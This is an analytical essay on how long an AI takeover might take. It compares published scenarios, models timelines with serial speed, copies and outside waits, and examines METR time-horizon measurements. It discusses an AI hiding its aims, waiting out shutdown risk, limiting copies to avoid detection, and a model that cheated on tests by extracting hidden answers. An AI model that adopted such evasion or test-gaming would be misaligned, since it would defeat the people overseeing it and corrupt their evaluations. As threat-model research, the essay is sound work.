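TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* makes persuasion the main route to takeover and lists long-horizon planning among the things its AI would use. This seems reasonable for an AI that has to win over strangers one by one, but an AI that a government already uses as an adviser would need less long-horizon planning.

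In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems hold back while companies buy more of them and give them more responsibility, much as would-be rebels hold off attacking until enough others are ready to join. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as individual systems getting caught stealing or lying, but doubts that these would make the world stop using AI. The wait could be long without requiring much work from the AI systems, since human buyers do most of the work of deploying them.

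The AI in *AI 2027* also waits. In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup, but people might still switch it off, so it prefers to gain power gradually. By the end of that month humans have probably lost their last chance to regain control. AXRP's host asked why the AI then waits more than two years before killing people, and Lifland answered that it has little to lose by waiting and wants to be extremely sure it can survive alone. Its main remaining worries are rare events such as an asteroid strike. Lifland also put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than half, and Agent-5 had already gained lasting control without killing anyone.

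In this story, an AI that wanted only lasting control would therefore need about four months from September 2027, while one that wanted complete safety from humans would need nearly three years. Even four months may understate the work involved, because hundreds of thousands of copies of the AI are thinking many times faster than people.

Waiting is harder for an AI that people might replace. Companies retire models and train new ones, so a system that plans to attempt takeover in ten years needs its successors to share its goals. Agent-4 deals with this problem first. The decades-long wait that IAI suggests would require an AI to solve it many times or never be replaced.

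### How much can a story prove?

The speed of events in these scenarios is a choice, sometimes made for reasons unrelated to AI. Lifland told AXRP that his team didn't feel strongly about the exact gap between superintelligence and the final attack, and hadn't thought much about it. Changing the date of superhuman AI, or making progress twice as slow, would have meant rewriting much of the story, so the team made few such changes. They also kept a single leading company after they began to expect a closer race. A closer race could make secrecy harder, because rival companies' AI systems might help people catch a rogue one.

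The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the one its authors considered most likely for AI that matches people at nearly everything, but their medians were later. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The forecasts have since moved in both directions. By Lifland's account, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches people at nearly everything slipped from 2028 to about 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using it for coding. These revisions change when a takeover might start more than how long it would take.

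The AI Futures Project estimated in mid-2026 that reality was moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. That is a good result for a detailed forecast made more than a year earlier, but it covers only the part before Agent-4 exists, which the project based largely on existing trends. For the later part, the forecasters had to guess the strategy of systems smarter than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The scenario's accuracy about coding tools in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how long an AI would take to capture a government.

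Agreement among the scenarios also can't confirm them, because they aren't independent. Karnofsky starts by recapping Bostrom's argument, and the later authors belong to the same small community and have read the same books. In most of the scenarios the AI hides first and fights later, which may be right, but this is one idea repeated several times.

A further problem is that adding detail to a story makes it seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, although two events together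 can't be more likely than either one alone. The invasion provided a reason for suspending relations, which made that outcome easier to imagine.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that sceptics of AI takeover scenarios object that a series of individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Lifland thinks there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of Agent-4 developing the particular goals it does. The other details of the race ending can only lower that probability. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) calls its own illustrative takeover story "quite unlikely" when taken alone.

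Defenders of scenarios reply that critics of a concrete story have to name the step they don't believe. Lifland adds that leaving out every unlikely event would also be misleading. If there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens, a story built from the most likely outcome each month would never include such an event, but the chance of five years without one is only about 16%.

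The stronger reply is that a takeover could happen in many ways, so its total probability can be much higher than that of any one route. If there were a thousand mutually exclusive routes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, the total chance would be 10%. According to The Argument, Yudkowsky and Soares are careful to present their story as only one possibility, and TakeOverBench says the same of its persuasion story. Bostrom likewise draws conclusions about what a superintelligence would do without knowing its methods, much as one can be confident that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting any of the moves.

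The chess comparison works only if the better player starts with enough pieces. A grandmaster without a queen and both rooks might well lose to a decent club player, and an AI that people can still switch off has a similar handicap. The argument that there are many routes to takeover is also limited, because the routes can share a requirement. If every route needed people to miss or ignore an AI's intentions while they could still stop it, and there was a 20% chance of that, the total chance of takeover could not exceed 20%, however many routes there were.

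Comparing scenarios is useful mainly for finding what they all require. In every scenario where an AI acts for itself, it depends for a time on people who could still stop it, if only while they are building it. The scenarios don't all require a robot economy, since Clymer's AI bargains for human labour instead, or escape from the company, since Agent-4 never leaves. The period of dependence ranges from about four months in *AI 2027* to an indefinite wait in Karnofsky's essay. It is shorter if people hand over power quickly, however well the AI can plan.

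## How far can fast thinking and many copies shorten the timetable?

The AI in *AI 2027* can gain control in about four months partly because it thinks fast and runs as many copies. *Serial speed*, how quickly one agent gets through a chain of steps, shortens every step that the agent does itself. *Parallel copies* let many agents work on different things at once, which helps only where steps don't depend on one another. Neither shortens the wait for a physical process, such as concrete setting.

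### A formula for elapsed time

The same three parts make up the length of any large project:

elapsed time = outside waits + serial work / speed + divisible work / (speed × copies)

Outside waits are delays that thinking can't shorten, such as waiting for a delivery or a vote. Serial work consists of steps that each depend on the one before. Divisible work can be split among many agents at once, so METR doesn't count it as one long task. Both kinds of work are measured in human hours, the time a skilled person would need. Speed is how many times faster than that person the agent works.

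Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover needs 200,000 hours of human work, or a hundred people working for a year. One tenth of that work must be done one step at a time. The AI runs 10,000 copies, each working day and night at 20 times human speed, and has to wait 90 days for things outside its control.

The serial work takes 20,000 / 20 = 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. The divisible work takes 180,000 / (20 × 10,000) = 0.9 hours, or 54 minutes. Adding the 90 days of waiting gives about 132 days. The serial work alone would take one person ten years at 2,000 hours a year. Hiring more people would shorten this only if they could hand the work over between shifts.

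Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change to the example | Elapsed time (days) | Of which thinking (days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 132 | 42 |
| 1 copy | 507 | 417 |
| 100 copies | 135 | 45 |
| 1 million copies | 132 | 42 |
| Human speed | 924 | 834 |
| 5 times human speed | 257 | 167 |
| 200 times human speed | 94 | 4 |
| 1% of the work is serial | 94 | 4 |
| Half of the work is serial | 298 | 208 |
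| 10 days of outside waits | 52 | 42 |
| 3 years of outside waits | 1,137 | 42 |

The first hundred copies shorten the timetable by more than a year, but the next 9,900 shorten it by less than four days. After that, only more speed, less serial work or shorter waits make a noticeable difference, and even infinite speed would leave the 90 days of waiting.

The limit on the speedup from copies is a case of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for computers with several processors. If a fraction *p* of a job is divisible and *N* processors share it, the job runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*) times faster than on one processor. If *p* is 0.9, the speedup can't exceed ten, however large *N* is. Without the waits, the elapsed-time formula gives the same ratio of the time for one copy to the time for *N* copies. The waits lower the limit further, so 10,000 copies finish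 the example less than four times faster than one copy.

The formula may understate what an AI could do, for two reasons. It adds waiting time to thinking time, but an AI could do much of its thinking while it waits. If it could do all of the work during the waits, the example would take 90 days. The formula also treats surplus copies as idle, but they could check one another's work or try several approaches at once, which would improve the odds of success even if it saved no time.

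### How fast are agents, and how many could run?

Twenty times human speed is faster than most current evidence supports. METR finds that agents are typically "several times faster than humans" on the tasks they succeed at. Much of this speed comes from taking fewer actions, since agents often write a program in one go and have less to look up. METR gives no exact figure because speed varies with the company running the model and the agent's setup. At five times human speed, the example takes 257 days.

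The speed advantage also depends on the kind of work. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) reports that agents doing screen-and-mouse work are no faster than people and sometimes slower, and that they take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. An AI attempting takeover would presumably need to do more than write code, so its average speed might be well below its programming speed.

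Forecasts for the near future are much higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. *Counting AGIs* quotes similar expectations from people who have worked at the leading companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, suggested perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon followed by speeds of ten times human or more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei imagined millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed. Using the *AI 2027* figures shortens the worked example from 132 days to 107. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the higher speed, and the extra 990,000 copies account for less than an hour.

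The supply of copies looks much less limiting than speed. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers will make from 2025 to 2027. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) describes the method. Epoch started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, converted these into a number of chips, and multiplied by how many agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a total of 33–171 million agents using the best current models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140–700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

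These are estimates of what the hardware could support, and delays in building data centres could postpone its use. 01.me estimated that the world had only 6.8 million full-time "AI workers" in early 2026, counting a 40-hour week for each. But Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

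Even at the bottom of Epoch's range, 10,000 copies would use only about 1/3,300 of total capacity. But *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, so an AI running unauthorised copies would often be competing with paying customers for that capacity. Copies would also usually run more slowly if each chip served many of them at once.

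### What do large teams of agents lose?

The formula leaves out the time agents need to agree on who does what, exchange results and fit the pieces together. Frederick Brooks described this problem among human programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month*, where he warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of teams of one to five identical agents on coding jobs with twenty subtasks each. In some jobs nearly all of the subtasks were independent, and in others most depended on one another. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the median speedup over a single agent was 1.36. When the agents chose their own subtasks, it was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent.

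The agents in the self-organising teams edited the same files at the same time, overwrote each other's work and started subtasks before finishing the ones they depended on. These teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned work. One advantage of self-organisation was that an agent that finished early could take over work from a slower one.

Amdahl's law held as an upper limit in these tests, but teams often fell short of it. On jobs that were 90% divisible, like the worked example, the limit for five agents was about 3.6 times the speed of one. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash mostly stayed well below the limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short. These models are no longer the best available, and the jobs were small enough that a little confusion could waste much of the time. The experiment is better evidence of what kinds of losses occur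 than of how large they would be in a project lasting months.

Larger teams have more serious coordination problems. If 10,000 agents all talk to one another, they need about 50 million connections, whereas a single coordinator needs only about 10,000. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested teams of up to nine and found that communication grew faster than the number of agents. The system in *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (2025) got nearly proportional gains up to 500 agents. Beyond that, reaching agreement took up most of the running time, and people occasionally had to step in to break a deadlock. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes specialised roles, fewer conversations and a coordinator to combine the results, as in most human organisations.

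Much larger teams have already done useful work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations describing fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formal verification. The whole effort took less than five days with the same number of copies as in the worked example, but we can't infer from this how long 100 agents would have needed. Mathematics also involves almost none of the outside waits, such as deliveries and votes, that a takeover would.

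The futurist Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly solve problems sooner and do much less to make harder problems solvable. As an example of diminishing returns, Naam reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This comparison may understate how much extra agents help, because experiments also need scarce chips and one well-designed experiment can be worth several poor ones.

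AI copies may coordinate better than people because new copies can start with everything the existing ones know, and can share code and results without years of training (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). However, identical copies also share their blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Bohr.

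In the worked example, most of these losses add little time. If coordination wasted 99% of the copies' effort, 10,000 copies would do the work of 100, and the takeover would take less than four days longer. The delay would be greater if coordination added serial work, for example because every copy had to wait while one combined the results. Doubling the serial work would add another 42 days.

### What can't be hurried?

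Laboratory work is slow because cells grow and chemicals react at their own pace. A lab can run a thousand independent experiments side by side, but it has to run experiments in order when each depends on the result of the previous one. Trammell makes the same point about AI research, where parts of a training run have to wait for earlier calculations. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run.

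Manufacturing has longer delays. Trammell imagines trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, so the delay depends partly on their tools.

Building a factory takes longer than improving one. According to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, a new memory-chip factory costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to start operating. Robots are also scarce. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production is doubling every six months. At that rate, they would need nearly five years to reach the million robots a month that *AI 2027* depicts by the end of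 2028. But Epoch assumes that human engineers and managers run the expansion, which is not the case in *AI 2027*.

Shipping is a smaller obstacle. Heavy goods take weeks to cross an ocean, but an AI could avoid much of the wait by using equipment already in the right place.

Human decisions are harder to predict. Committees meet on fixed dates, and officials consult other officials. Trust takes time because people want to see how a system behaves before they rely on it. Many copies can build up a record quickly, but a good record on easy jobs may not reassure someone who wants to know what the system will do when it has a chance to misbehave.

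People who expect a fast takeover and people who expect a slow one disagree mainly about these waits. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a "speed superintelligence", a mind that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Because the outside world would seem to it to move in slow motion, Bostrom expects such a mind to prefer working with digital things. At 10,000 times human speed, the serial work in the example would take two hours, but the 90 days of waiting would remain unless the AI found a route with less waiting. It might simulate an experiment instead of running it, or bargain for the use of existing factories, as the AI does in Clymer's scenario.

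Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect people and organisations to limit how fast AI changes the world. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. On this view, the worked example should include years of waiting on the outside world, so even enormous gains in thinking speed would hardly change the total.

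This is a strong argument about how soon AI will transform the economy, but it applies less well to takeover. An AI seeking power needs only the decisions its plan depends on, not the cooperation of every company and ministry. Institutions also sometimes move quickly. Singh's colonels chose sides within hours, and the committee in *AI 2027* keeps using a system under suspicion because it fears falling behind China.

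Much of the slow spread may also happen before the takeover begins. In the future Bales describes, people have already put AI inside military and economic systems. An AI that starts today would have to wait for that or find a way to do without it. The 90 days in the example could therefore be far too long or far too short, depending on how far AI has already spread when the takeover begins.

### Does speed make a takeover harder to notice?

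A shorter timetable brings the payoff closer, which matters to an AI that gives less weight to distant rewards. It also gives people less time to discover the plan. Suppose they have a 1% chance of discovering it each day. Over 132 days the chance of discovery is about 73%, and over ten years it is a near certainty. If the AI could finish in 30 days, the chance would fall to 26%.

Whether the AI is discovered may depend more on how much it does than on how many days it takes. Doing 200,000 hours of work in 132 days means doing as much each day as about 190 people working eight-hour shifts. Human reviewers would struggle to read it all, though AI monitoring systems could keep up more easily. Working faster doesn't remove the traces the work leaves, and may make them more conspicuous.

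Running more copies also raises the risk of exposure. If each copy had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the plan away, the chance of exposure would be 63% with 10,000 copies and 1% with 100. In the worked example, the smaller team takes less than four days longer. An AI worried about secrecy might therefore use far fewer copies than it could run.

Speed could be a bigger advantage once people have noticed a takeover attempt. In 2024, South Korea's parliament took about two and a half hours to vote down martial law. In that time, an agent working at 20 times human speed could do 50 hours' worth of human thinking, but it couldn't make soldiers drive across Seoul any faster.

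## How long are the tasks that AI agents can complete?

Extra speed and copies help only if the agents can do the work. The worked example gave the AI 20,000 hours of serial work and assumed that it would succeed. No test has come near that length. The best measurements come from METR and had reached 27 hours by November 2026.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays contractors to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally work with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A program scores the results. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which for one hour and four hours would be two hours.

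*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. If too few people succeed, METR instead uses an expert's estimate of how long the task takes a person. It did so for 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the task set used for most of its 2026 results.

Each agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, using the following equation for the probability *p* that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

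log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how steeply its odds fall as tasks get longer. Every doubling of *t* lowers the log-odds by β, whether the task goes from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, so the right side is zero and *t* = 2^(α/β). The 80% time horizon is the length at which the odds are four to one.

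OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR results reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two points determine the whole curve and give a β of about 0.56, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%.

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's chance of success on the fitted curve |
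|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could skew the result. The size of the drop still matters for takeover, because a 50% success rate is much less useful to an AI that gets one chance to deceive a committee than to a programmer who can check the code and ask again.

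The curve also averages over very uneven results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies would help with the mixed third. But if GPT-5 kept failing the tasks it had always failed, even 10,000 attempts at each task would only raise its success rate to about two thirds.

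### What the hours mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work on its own. For example, *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, described METR's test as measuring how many hours an AI can keep working without human help. An agent with a short horizon can still run for days if it has only easy tasks to do, or if it gets stuck.

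An agent that solved a thousand one-hour maths problems would have shown only a one-hour horizon, even though the problems add up to a thousand hours of work. METR's example of a genuinely long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent can't hand the tenth hour of that job to a new copy of itself without also passing on what it learned in the first nine.

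METR times people who are new to the work. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can replace a day of an experienced employee's work.

### From four minutes to 27 hours

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had reached about an hour. GPT-5 passed two hours that August. By the end of the year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

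In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks and scored about 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

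By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the need to build harder ones as capabilities advanced. When an agent succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to locate its limit precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra advised against taking the 12-hour estimate literally.

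In METR's November 2026 report, which added much longer tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Cotra's January forecast was therefore close after all, although it concerned the older tasks. Some news coverage rounded the result up. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) described it as about a working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

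Time horizons have grown faster since 2024. An analysis from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, estimated that they grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently. Growing tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's November figure. The analysis also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. METR had seen no such slowdown by November.

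The 3.6-month doubling time is approximate. An increase from one hour to 27 hours in the twenty months after March 2025 implies a doubling every 4.2 months. The two measurements used different tasks, so the difference is weak evidence of a slower trend, but it gives some idea of how precise the estimate is.

### Tasks that need judgment

The 27-hour figure applies only to tasks where a program can check the answer. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them. Models did much worse on METR's tasks that call for judgment.

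In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs as possible additions to their own work. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

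METR has only a few such tasks and no time horizon for them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. It's therefore impossible to say whether judgment is improving at anything like one doubling every 3.6 months.

AI agents may improve more slowly at tasks whose success is hard to check, because reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. A program can provide that signal by running code or checking a proof, but the signal is hard to provide when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with less checkable answers.

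A takeover would involve both kinds of work. Breaking into a computer system gives quick, clear feedback, but deciding whether an official is bluffing, or whether to act this year or next, gives almost none until it is too late to change the decision. The 27-hour figure is some evidence about the first kind of work and very little about the second, even setting aside how agents perform on messy real tasks.

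### How reliable are the numbers?

In METR's equation, each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes the task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the equation's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data, which they allowed to take any shape that never decreased.

They also fitted a second model based on item-response theory, which exam boards use to estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. This model gives every task its own difficulty, so one can compare how hard a task is for AI with how long it takes a person. Both models were better than METR's approach at predicting results that hadn't been used to fit them.

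Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get more difficult as their length increases from about 2 to 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was already within the 2-to-30-minute range, so part of the early growth was less impressive than it looked. Present horizons are well beyond that range, where METR's assumption works fairly well. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

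The human times are another source of error. METR treats each one as exact, although it may rest on only a few attempts or an expert's guess. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

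METR averages only the times of people who complete a task. Someone who gives up after ten hours has no effect on the task's recorded time, so hard tasks appear to take less time than they do. Counting people's failed attempts made the horizons 28–47% longer.

An error that changes every human time by the same proportion doesn't affect the doubling time. If every human time is half what it should be, every horizon is too, but horizons still take the same time to double. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests one that he couldn't test, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the longest tasks would have taken an average contractor longer than METR recorded, and horizons would be growing faster than they appear to be.

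METR's choices of method also affect its estimates more than they used to. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, the part of the fitting that stops a curve from following noise too closely. Correcting it cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

A more basic objection is that the scale may show only which model is better, not by how much. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a small gain on any benchmark could reflect a very large gain in real capability, or the reverse. If so, we can't infer from a doubled time horizon how much closer a model is to having the capabilities a takeover needs. The essay also argues that for some achievements, any success rate above zero would be transformative. Takeover is surely one of them,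 since it would only have to succeed once.

### The model that cheated

An agent's time horizon is much harder to estimate when the agent cheats. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the final tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

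The result depends on how METR scores attempts in which the agent cheated. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may underestimate the agent, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. The published estimates ran from 11.3 to 270 hours, and 新智元 gives a confidence interval of 5 to 11,400 hours, the top of which is more than five years of full-time work.

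The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or more than sixteen months of progress at the current rate. One scoring decision therefore matters more than all the statistical corrections combined. METR adds that its instructions can affect how often the agent cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is better evidence of what it is willing to do than of how long a project it could complete. Most of these exploits work only because a test has an answer hidden within reach, and an AI trying to run a chip factory would have no expected answer to look up. This weakens the case for counting the cheating when assessing takeover, even though an AI trying to seize power would have no reason to follow the rules.

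### When would the trend reach a project the size of a takeover?

Counting doublings from 27 hours in November 2026 gives the date when the trend would reach any given task length. A work month of 167 hours is 167 / 27 = 6.2 times as long, which is 2.6 doublings, or about nine months at 3.6 months each. The last column of the table uses the slower pace from before 2024, when horizons tripled each year, doubling about every 7.6 months.

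| Task length | Human hours | Doublings needed | Months at the current pace | Months at the pre-2024 pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work month | 167 | 2.6 | 9 | 20 |
| Work year | 2,000 | 6.2 | 22 | 47 |
| Ten person-years | 20,000 | 9.5 | 34 | 72 |
| A hundred person-years | 200,000 | 12.9 | 46 | 98 |

At the current pace, agents would be able to complete tasks of one work month around September 2027 and tasks of a hundred person-years in the autumn of 2030. If the starting point of 27 hours were wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, every date would move by only about four months. An error in the pace would matter far more, because halving the pace would double every number of months in the table.

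Growth in task length could speed up or slow down. METR fits an exponential trend partly because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, but it also notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. The data therefore can't show where growth will level off, if it does.

AI could also speed up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times), probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. If each doubling in the length of tasks that agents can complete took 10% less time than the one before, agents would reach tasks of one work year in 17 months instead of 22, and tasks of a hundred person-years in 27 months instead of 46.

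These dates are for a 50% chance of success. If the gap between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons is typical, 80% reliability would come about nine months later. The dates also apply only to the kind of work METR tests. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If a skill's horizon is now a hundred times shorter, about 16 minutes, and improves at the same rate, it would reach each length two years later.

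The forecast for a work month needs the fewest assumptions. It depends on the current pace lasting another nine months and on the human times for the new tasks, which Faisal says are mostly estimates, being roughly right. METR could check the forecast directly by timing people, but this is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

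For work-year tasks, the same exercise would take 200,000 hours and cost more than $60 million at the same rate. It would also take a year, and if the trend continued, horizons would grow tenfold in that time, making the measurement out of date before it was finished. The measure would also mean something different, because METR times newcomers, and somebody who spends a year on a project doesn't remain a newcomer. Much of their later work depends on what they learned earlier in the project.

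A hundred person-years (about 200,000 hours) has no clear meaning on METR's scale. People complete projects of that size only in teams, so much of the work can be split up, and work that can be split up doesn't count towards task length. An indivisible task of that length would take one person two and a half working lives, so nobody could be timed completing it.

In the worked example, an agent's time horizon should be compared with the 20,000 hours of serial work, which the trend reaches in 34 months, around the autumn of 2029. This is an upper limit on the horizon needed, because work that has to happen in order isn't necessarily one long task. A builder can lay bricks in sequence for ten years without ever facing a problem longer than a day.

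## Do measured task lengths predict success against opponents in the open world?

The 27-hour time horizon comes from tasks where nobody is trying to make the agent fail and failure has no consequences for it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that people who share METR's results often take them to mean that AI will soon replace much of the human workforce. Applying the results to takeover requires a larger extrapolation, because a takeover attempt would differ from a benchmark task in at least six ways.

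| | Benchmark task | Takeover attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The instructions state it | The AI has to work out what counts as success at each stage |
| Scoring | A program checks the result | Results can be ambiguous or take months to appear |
| Retries | The agent can fail and start again | One failure might end the attempt |
| Opposition | Usually none | People respond, with help from other AI systems |
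| Secrecy | The agent can work openly | The AI has to look harmless for at least part of the time |
| Dependence on people | The test supplies what the agent needs | Officials, suppliers or computer owners have to cooperate |

Researchers have measured the effects of the first two differences fairly well. There is much less evidence about the other four.

### Unclear goals and human judges

METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), scored its longer tasks for "messiness", giving one point for each of 16 features that make real work difficult. These features include mistakes that can't be undone, an environment that changes while the agent works, and a competitor who exploits poor play. Each additional feature lowered agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points, after accounting for task length. But agents improved at a similar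 pace on messy and tidy tasks.

The average task scored only about 3 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. A takeover attempt would score close to 16. The penalty of 8 percentage points per point of messiness can't stay constant that far up the scale, since 13 extra points would lower the success rate by more than 100 percentage points. We can therefore conclude that messiness would hurt a takeover attempt, but we can't estimate by how much.

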